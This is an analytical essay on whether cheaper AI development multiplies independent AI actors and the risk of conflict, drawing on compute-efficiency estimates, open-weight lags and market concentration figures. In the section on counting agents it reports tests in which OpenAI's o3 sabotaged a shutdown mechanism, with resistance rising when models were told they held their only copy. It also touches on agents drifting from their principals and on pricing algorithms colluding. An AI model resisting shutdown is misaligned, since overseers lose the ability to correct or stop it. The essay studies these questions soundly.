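# Does cheaper AI development increase the number of independent AI actors and the risk of conflict?

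## What counts as an independent AI actor, and what counts as conflict

Developers train an AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and therefore a lot of money. The cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling for years, partly because chips improve and partly because researchers find methods that need less compute. A common worry is that cheaper AI will reach more companies, states and groups, and that the more of them there are, the more likely some are to come into conflict.

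Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that as training gets more efficient, more actors can train models with dangerous capabilities, which complicates coordination and so raises the chance of accidents and misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that the more actors can do frontier development, the harder it is to arrange a pause that all of them observe. Neither conclusion is about conflict. Accidents and misuse can happen without any developer acting against another, and it takes a further argument to show that difficulty coordinating leads to sabotage, coercion or war.

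The argument that cheaper AI development leads to more independent actors, and then to conflict, has at least four steps, and any of them can fail. A fall in cost lets newcomers in only if cost was what kept them out. Newcomers who could build a system may rent one instead, which makes them dependent on its maker. Independent actors may have little to do with one another, and those who do interact may trade, settle their disputes, or leave each other alone.

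### Four different costs

"The cost of AI" can refer to several different costs, which have not all changed in the same way. One is the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These figures are old and describe models that are now weak, but they show how fast this cost can fall.

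The cost of training the best model available has gone the other way. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the compute that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Taken together, those rates imply that the bill for the largest run nearly tripled each year. A newcomer could therefore find last year's frontier cheaper to reach and this year's dearer, both at once. (Pilz and colleagues separate an access effect, by which a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, by which a fixed budget buys more.)

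A drop in the cost of running existing models can multiply the number of AI systems in use without adding any developers. *Artificial Influence* (2023) put the cost of running an open-source model the size of GPT-3 at under $20 an hour on rented chips, when training one probably cost millions.

Copying an existing model is the cheapest way to get one. *Artificial Influence* points out that stolen weights, unlike a stolen centrifuge, can spread across the whole internet. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and Pilz and colleagues stress that developers cannot reverse such a release. Adapting a published model to a new purpose usually costs more than copying it but far less than training one from scratch. The number of parties with a capable model could therefore jump overnight even if the cost of training stayed the same.

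### Whom to count

People who say the number of AI actors is growing may mean any of four groups: frontier developers, whose best models are at or near the highest capability of the time; everyone who trains models; organisations that deploy AI, whether or not they trained it; or running agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal, usually through software tools. The number of deployers and agents can grow enormously while the number of frontier developers stays flat.

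*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only the frontier companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Counting the underlying models instead of the products would reduce the total from 30 to a handful. The index selects for prominence (for instance, a developer worth at least $1 billion or a product with heavy search traffic), so it is a poor guide to small groups that run published weights on their own machines.

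Counts of running agents are even more misleading. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz traced these to roughly 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. It also reported that the platform could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

### Three tests of independence

An independent AI actor is a developer, state, organisation or deployed agent that can use AI to pursue its own aims and takes no direction from another actor being counted. Three tests help to apply this definition: whether the actor holds its own weights, whether it has its own principal (the person, firm or state on whose behalf it acts), and whether it has its own aims.

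The tests of weights, principals and aims give different results for Anthropic's *Project Deal*. In this experiment, for which Claude interviewed Anthropic employees in December 2025, copies of Claude bought and sold the employees' belongings for them over a week. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they made 186 deals. The agents fail the test of weights because the same company's models were on both sides of every deal. They pass the test of principals because each acted for a different employee. They pass the test of aims at least on price, since one side was trying to sell and the other to buy.

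The weights test matters less for conflict than one might expect, because two companies that rent the same model can still come into conflict with each other. The test does show whether someone else controls the model an actor uses. Staufer and colleagues warn that shared dependence on a few models creates single points of failure, through price changes, outages or safety lapses at the supplier. A party that runs published weights on its own hardware has no such supplier.

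*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) provides useful legal terms for the other two tests. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Thin identity is already hard to establish, because people have reasons to hide their links to their agents and starting a new agent is far easier than setting up a shell company. Thick identity is harder, because seventeen copies of a model working on one task might be one agent or seventeen, and agents built on rival companies' models can work as a team. Some agents also exist only for minutes, and nobody can yet determine a system's goals from its weights.

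Arbel and colleagues use identical twins to explain how the law should count agents. If the twins care only about themselves, punishing one for the other's crime deters neither, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, one will willingly take the blame for the other, and the law has to treat them as one. There is little evidence about which case copies of an AI model resemble. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, and models that already resisted shutdown did so more when warned that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies, but sensitivity to a prompt is weak evidence for that.

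They also hold that present systems already have goals of their own, distinct from those of makers and users, because a system's goals come from training data, rewards, prompts and circumstances that no human fully controls. Staufer and colleagues are more guarded, and use words like "pursue" and "choose" only as shorthand for computation. The number of actors depends heavily on this dispute. If agents only carry out instructions, there are as many actors as principals, however many agents each principal runs. But any agent that drifts from its instructions, or any cluster of copies that drifts together, is an additional actor that nobody meant to create. It seems sensible to count principals by default and add an agent only where there is evidence that it has departed from what its principal wanted.

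### Conflict and its neighbours

Actors with different aims are in conflict when they act against one another in ways that leave them all worse off than a settlement would have. Suppose two firms dispute a $1 million contract and have their agents attack each other's servers, which costs each firm $2 million. Almost any division of the contract would have been better for both. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

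*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome off that frontier among parties whose aims partly overlap and partly clash. Its examples include the depletion of a shared resource and a race to the bottom on legislation, and it acknowledges that others define conflict more narrowly. The narrow sense is better for asking whether more actors bring more conflict, because in the broad sense developers who cut corners on safety to keep up with each other are already in conflict, and the claim that more actors bring more conflict is partly true by definition.

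In the narrow sense, that case is a racing accident, meaning harm that occurs because competitors traded safety for speed. No one has to attack anyone, and the victims may be bystanders. In misuse, one party uses AI for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or terrorism, and the victims may have had no quarrel with that party and nothing to offer that would have persuaded it to stop. Misuse and conflict can overlap, as when a state uses AI to sabotage a rival's power grid, but much misuse needs only one willing actor.

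Hammond and colleagues sort failures among groups of AI agents into three modes, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Conflict occurs among agents with different goals, while miscoordination occurs among agents with the same goal. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which tell drivers to pull to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. Although neither model had anything to gain from blocking the road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models without this training.

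Collusion, the remaining mode, is cooperation where the public would rather have competition. After many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Investigators took this as a sign that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. If they are right, some harms may be worse with two actors than with many.

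Beneath the three modes Hammond and colleagues place seven risk factors:

- information asymmetries: one party knows something that another does not;
- network effects: a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training or competition favours agents that behave badly;
- destabilising dynamics: systems that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops;
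- commitment and trust: parties cannot make promises that others believe;
- emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security: many agents together open new routes of attack.

Hammond and colleagues list many ways for things to go wrong, but the length of the list isn't evidence that any item on it is common. They deliberately leave out almost all the possible benefits of having many agents. They also argue that more intelligent agents won't necessarily settle their differences. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point, arguing that bargaining well is a separate skill from acting competently and that intelligent humans have failed at it throughout history.

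### From contacts to harm

The expected harm from conflict over some period is a product of three terms:

Expected harm = number of contacts between actors × chance that a contact turns into conflict × harm per conflict

The chance of conflict is an average over all contacts, and the harm is an average over the conflicts that result. These averages can hide large differences between kinds of contact. In an invented example, shopping agents make ten million contacts a year, and one in 10,000 ends in a dispute that costs $20. The expected harm is $20,000. In the same year, two hostile states have ten tense encounters, each with a one in 100 chance of a clash that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion. Doubling the shopping agents' contacts would add only $20,000 to the total.

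Lower costs can change every term, and may reduce some of them. The number of contacts should grow as agents get cheaper to run, at a rate that depends on both the number of possible pairs and who deals with whom.

AI could raise or lower the chance of conflict. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), military systems that leave people less time to decide in a crisis raise the risk of unintended escalation. Yet in Ukraine, cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have arguably made massed armoured assault ruinously expensive, and relations tend to be more stable when defenders have the advantage. The same work notes that arms races between existing rivals are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, which suggests that who gains access may matter more than how many do. Outside the military, Hammond and colleagues think AI could search for settlements that people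 miss, monitor agreements or mediate, but the selfish incentives behind a dispute also push each side to use AI for advantage. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* also leaves the balance open. One of its counterarguments is that better information about who is ahead could calm an arms race, because rivals find racing worthwhile only if they are unsure who will win.

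It is also unclear whether cheaper AI development would make each conflict more or less harmful. The same budget buys a more capable system each year, so a conflict between minor actors could do more damage. But the biggest spenders also get better models, and Pilz and colleagues suggest they could use these for defence, such as by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers may have such a large advantage that even a much better model would not protect the defender.

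## How falling costs change who can build a capable system

Pilz and colleagues derive both the access effect and the performance effect from a simple model that runs from money to compute to performance.

### From money to performance

A developer that wants to train a model first has to pay for compute. How much it gets for each dollar depends on hardware price performance, which improves as chips get faster and cheaper. The developer then uses the compute to train a model. How well that model performs depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance the training method gets out of a given amount of compute. If i is the investment in dollars, b the compute budget and p the performance, then:

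b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for hardware price performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. Performance is directly measurable, for example by how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code. Pilz and colleagues assume a model gains a capability once its performance passes some threshold.

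Both functions improve over time, so a fixed investment buys more performance next year than it does today, which is called the performance effect. If spending more always buys more performance, this implies the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less to reach over time. For example, if $10 million will buy a better model next year than it does now, then matching today's $10 million model next year must cost less than $10 million. On a graph of performance against investment, the two effects describe the same shift of the curve, as a move up for the performance effect and a move left for the access effect.

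Pilz and colleagues trace how one capability, "Capability X", spreads among three actors: a large compute investor that spends heavily to develop the most advanced models, a secondary actor such as a company that trains models for its own products, and an individual with very little compute. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three. By then the other two have much better models than the individual, and the ranking of the three actors has not changed.

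The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can only use models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the growth at the largest investors. Frontier developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends favour the leaders, but small actors can often rent, download or steal a model they could never afford to train.

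### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $900 million to train the first model with some capability and doubles its training budget every year. The table shows what it would cost a newcomer to reproduce the original capability if costs fall threefold or sixfold a year.

| Years after first model | Cost of same capability, falling threefold a year | Cost of same capability, falling sixfold a year | Leader's training budget |
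|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| 1 | $300 million | $150 million | $1.8 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | $25 million | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | $33 million | $4 million | $7.2 billion |

A newcomer with $100 million has to wait two years to match the leader's original capability if costs fall at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster one. But after two years the leader's budget has grown from nine times the newcomer's to 36 times. If the newcomer still has only $100 million, it will need another 3.3 years to reach the leader's new level at the slower rate, or two years at the faster one, so it is further behind than when it started.

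Leaders' actual budgets have probably grown faster than this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware price performance improves about 1.3-fold a year. These figures imply that spending on the largest runs has nearly quadrupled each year.

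### How fast costs fall

Most researchers estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, rather than the dollar cost, which should fall somewhat faster because chips also improve. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, and this figure is a common reference point. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. More recent estimates are mostly higher and vary widely.

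Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. The plausible range runs from no decline to fiftyfold a year, largely because the LLaMA families give different estimates. The two older families imply a four- or fivefold decline and LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues don't know why.

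Much higher figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at which models reached each capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median across levels, and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. The author expected a 20-fold decline the following year, with an 80% chance of a decline between twofold and 200-fold.

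The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, or how quickly a capability that somebody already has becomes cheaper for others. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such outputs, whereas MIRI included them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also warns that better algorithms may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. Catch-up is the better measure for judging who can gain access.

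MIRI's numbers are fragile, though. The decline at individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some of the trend lines ran through only two models. One critic, commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, pointed out that developers may tune newer models for benchmarks. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. The same critic still thought threefold was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

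*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the existing estimates and gives an in-between guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would matter for newcomers, since a developer can read about an algorithm in a paper but may have to pay for good data.

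These averages may hide a difference between large and small developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed. Most of the improvements they tested helped about equally at every scale, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. But switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which underlie today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one. If the biggest discoveries work like this, they help developers with large budgets more than those with small ones, and the performance effect is strongest for the leaders. However, the experiments left out improvements in data and used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying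 the result to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation.

A developer must also be able to afford to run its model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold annual decline to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. But the price of running frontier models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year over the same period, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was associated with higher spending on running the models. Someone who obtains a frontier-level model may therefore be unable to afford to use it much.

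### Distillation and open weights

A newcomer can avoid much of the cost of training through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a strong "teacher" model that already exists. The student learns from examples of good answers, so it doesn't have to work everything out from raw text. Epoch AI reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT is also tiny by current standards, so the saving could be different for a frontier model.

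Distillation therefore produces mostly an access effect. It brings followers closer to the teacher's level but does little to help anyone surpass it. A developer that relies on distillation needs leaders to keep training better models and needs access to their outputs. Once it has trained its student model, however, it holds the weights and can keep using them even if the leader cuts it off.

When a developer releases a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, others can use the model and pay almost none of the cost of training it. As of November 2025, according to *The Price of Progress*, open-weight models offered the best performance for the money at low and medium prices, while closed models made the fewest errors overall.

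Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, so people wait about that long for a free model of similar capability. Epoch AI measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the lag has not shrunk, but the change is too small to say that it is growing.

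*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar result using a different index. As of June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

The real lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be seven or eight months. However, some private testers use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

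A rough calculation suggests that efficiency gains available to everyone can't fully explain a lag as short as four months. Suppose the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and their methods become six times as efficient each year. Their effective compute, the product of the two, then grows thirtyfold a year, or about threefold in four months. A follower with equally good methods and a third of the leaders' compute would be about four months behind. With a tenth of their compute, it would be about eight months behind. So if open-weight developers use much less than a third of the leaders' compute, something else must help explain the short lag, possibly distillation, unusually good methods, or test scores that overstate their models' abilities.

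### The case of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known example of a newcomer catching up with much less compute. Epoch AI judged it at least as good as Meta's Llama 3 405B, although DeepSeek had trained it with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. According to Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, while Meta's took about 30.84 million on the more powerful H100s. American export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips.

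DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, researchers' salaries, data collection and preparation, and the cost of keeping enough chips available for all of that work. It also leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. Building V3 from scratch would have cost far more than the final run, unless the developer already knew exactly what to do.

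Comparing DeepSeek with Llama also makes DeepSeek look better. The critic of MIRI's estimates described Llama 3.1 405B as widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. A comparison with a more efficient model would probably show a smaller saving.

DeepSeek's methods were useful to large developers as well as small ones. Josephson found that the most important methods work best at large scale, and Epoch AI expected them to improve performance even in training runs of unprecedented size. Leading developers that adopted them could therefore build better models than before. DeepSeek-V3 made an existing level of performance cheaper to reach and gave the largest developers a reason to spend more, much as the model of Pilz and colleagues would predict.

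### Whether small developers catch up

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep their lead as long as better performance remains worth having. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the lead to fade. They compare two developers that start with $1,000 each. The leader's budget grows 3.6-fold a year, while the "meek" developer's stays at $1,000 (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026, *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance*). Both train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

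The argument depends on how a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as compute grows. In simplified form:

loss = E + k / C^α

C is effective compute, E is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, and k and α are constants. The exponent α is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a value of 0.093 for transformers, so using ten times as much compute removes only about a fifth of the loss above E.

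The meek developer's effective compute keeps growing even though its budget doesn't, so its avoidable loss shrinks towards zero. The leader's loss is lower, but can never fall below E. The gap between their losses therefore can't be larger than the meek developer's avoidable loss, and must eventually shrink too, however fast the leader's budget grows.

The gap between the two developers could take a long time to close. If α is 0.1 and chips and algorithms together make each dollar go four times as far every year, the gap widens for about five years, to 24% of the avoidable loss that both developers started with. It then falls to 18% after ten years and 6% after twenty. These figures assume that the leader's budget keeps growing, which would bring its spending to over $100 trillion on a training run by year twenty. Its budget would have to stop growing much earlier than that, so the gap would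 close sooner.

Pilz and colleagues accept that leaders lose ground when performance hits a ceiling or when returns diminish quickly. They disagree with *Meek Models* over whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what models can do. *Meek Models* assumes that developers keep training models to predict text drawn from a fixed distribution, and argues that differences in loss correspond to important differences in capability. Pilz and colleagues think a small gain in performance can sometimes push a model past a threshold and give it a capability that its rivals lack.

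There are good reasons to doubt that the *Meek Models* assumption will hold. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result applies to models that train on synthetic data or choose what to learn from, since such models might acquire skills that no human text contains. They also make an exception for adversarial settings, where a slight advantage can decide who wins. In algorithmic trading, an example from Pilz and colleagues, a marginally faster trader can take most of the profit. This exception matters especially for conflict, because a developer could be nearly as good as its rival by most measures and still lose every contest between them.

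A richer developer can also run more copies of its model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the *Meek Models* framework to the compute developers use to run models. Using more compute on a single task usually brings diminishing returns, which helps small developers. But a developer with ten times the compute could instead do roughly ten times as many tasks, even if no single answer were better.

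Competition might still help followers catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives conditions under which developers that lag on some capability close the gap. They must have more room to improve than the leader, and competition must give them a reason to improve. The argument is weaker for a developer that is far behind and gains very little from extra investment, which could easily be true of a newcomer that lacks the necessary data or expertise.

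So far the evidence fits Pilz and colleagues better. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. Several leading developers were therefore probably only months apart, but they all had large budgets. Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the frontier. Sharply diminishing returns might have been expected to slow the frontier, but Ho and colleagues estimate that it advanced almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

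None of this refutes *Meek Models*, which predicts that the gap will widen before it narrows. A better test would follow developers whose budgets stay small and fixed for several years. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's closest evidence is a comparison of commercial models at fixed running budgets, which shows rapid convergence but uses sparse data.

### Why greater efficiency can raise total spending

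Epoch AI published an argument that AI companies would buy more chips as training became more efficient. Each large training run would produce a better model, so developers would have more reason to pay for one. Cheaper AI would also encourage businesses to use it in place of other things they pay for, especially labour. After DeepSeek's success, many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips instead, since they could now do more with less.

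Whether total spending on AI rises depends on how well AI can substitute for those other things. Suppose a company can use AI only to answer customers' emails. Once it has answered them all, a fall in the price of AI just saves it money. If AI can also do the work of its accountants and programmers, the company may respond to lower prices by spending much of its wage bill on AI instead. Economists call how readily buyers switch from one good to another when relative prices change the elasticity of substitution. When this elasticity is above one, a fall in the price of AI increases AI's share of total spending.

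Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient. This is strong evidence that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase, because investors might have spent more anyway as they became more optimistic about AI.

As computers got cheaper, American spending on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though prices kept dropping. Epoch AI suggests that buyers had enough computers, much as few people want a second smartphone. It thinks AI could avoid the same decline if it learns to do most kinds of work, but accepts that total spending on compute would fall if AI stalled at roughly the level of existing chatbots and the market for them became saturated.

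If demand for better AI keeps growing, leading developers will probably put their savings into larger training runs, and the price of joining them will rise even as older capabilities become cheap. If demand levels off, the leaders will have less reason to raise their budgets and may cut them, so a newcomer with a steady budget will stop falling further behind. It still won't catch up unless the leaders' budgets fall to its level or better performance stops being useful, because the leaders will benefit from efficiency improvements too.

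## How many developers there are, and why the frontier stays hard to enter

About five developers are at the frontier of AI, around ten are within a year of it, and more than a dozen have matched GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Only the last group has clearly kept growing. Falling costs have let many developers match earlier frontier models, but few have matched the current ones.

### Three ways to count developers

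No other model matched GPT-4 for about a year after its release. Then, within four weeks, four other companies released models near or above its level, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (2024).

Epoch AI instead counts models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, about half its estimate for GPT-4. It reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware, then searched leaderboards for lesser-known models that scored as well as models above that threshold. Where developers had disclosed too little, it inferred training compute from test scores. For models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

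By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above the threshold. They came from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Z.ai, Huawei, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of the 33.

More than twelve developers could match GPT-4. The list of twelve omits DeepSeek because DeepSeek-V3 used too little compute to qualify, even though it matches Llama 3.1 405B, which is on the list. The list also stops in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports that about two new models a month passed the compute threshold during 2024, each costing tens of millions of dollars. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

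The number of models close behind the leaders has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that, historically, a median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. That number has risen by about 11% a year since 2010, though the trend is weak. The report also projected that the number of models above 10^26 operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. The growth rates differ because 10^26 operations gets cheaper every year, whereas a tenth of the largest run gets more expensive as that run grows.

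If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 17 months behind. By compute alone, very few developers are within a year of the frontier. More are within a year by test scores, because followers can make up for some of the missing compute with good methods and distillation. At least three Chinese companies seem close enough: Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro offers "near-frontier performance" at a tenth of the price, according to the leaderboard Arena (2026). With five American developers, that makes eight, and a few other Chinese companies may also qualify.

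Epoch AI believes those five American developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each was using in December 2025 for research, training and running models, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
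| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimates come from company accounts, analysts' reports and disclosures about electrical power. They are especially uncertain for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between AI research and other businesses. Epoch AI hasn't yet made similar estimates for Chinese developers.

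A developer with more compute doesn't necessarily have better models. OpenAI probably had the most compute a year earlier, but on 22 November 2026 it had no model in the top ten of Arena's text ranking, which ranks 427 models by users' votes. Google, Meta and Anthropic held all ten places. The scores were close, though, and on the usual interpretation of such ratings, users would prefer the first-placed model to the tenth only about 54% of the time. Everyday chat is also a poor test of what frontier models can do, so this ranking doesn't justify dropping OpenAI from the frontier.

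Willison's count of companies with models at GPT-4's level in March 2024 was also five. The group's members have changed since then, but there's no clear sign that the group has grown.

### How concentrated development is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is a common measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. One firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so the market with the 70% firm is about as concentrated as one with two equal firms.

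Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for the whole AI supply chain from figures available in July 2026. American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers, by models released in 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Model use, by provider | 1,149 | 9 |
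| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the chip to its memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, describes frontier systems as increasingly concentrated among a few organisations, although the score of 490 suggests that model development is wide open. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 19 came from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba.

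Both use data from Epoch AI, but they count different models. Akimitsu's score covers 164 models released in 2025, which he calls "frontier models". Epoch AI reserves that term for models in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Development looks more concentrated when the criteria for inclusion are stricter. The same formula gives an HHI of roughly 900 for Stanford's 95 notable models and about 1,370 for Epoch AI's 33 models above 10^25 operations, although those 33 span more than two years. For compute use, it gives about 2,200 if the five American developers are treated as the whole market, which overstates the concentration because it leaves out everyone else.

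Akimitsu's figure for model use has a different problem. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out what big developers sell directly to customers. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Yet China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Lower prices explain some of the gap between usage and revenue, but OpenRouter's customers are probably also unusually willing to use Chinese models.

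Model development is far more concentrated by country than by company. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,000. Akimitsu reports a rise to 5,539 in 2026, but that figure is based on only 23 models. If the relevant actors are states, there may be only two at the frontier, however many companies each has.

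Stanford HAI also counted slightly fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, which had 98, and both years were below 2023, which had 119. I put little weight on the latest drop.

 

The web edition of the same chapter uses updated Stanford HAI data, which raises the 2025 count from 50 to 59 for American models and from 30 to 35 for Chinese ones. The update adds 14 models, far more than the three by which 2025 fell short of 2024.

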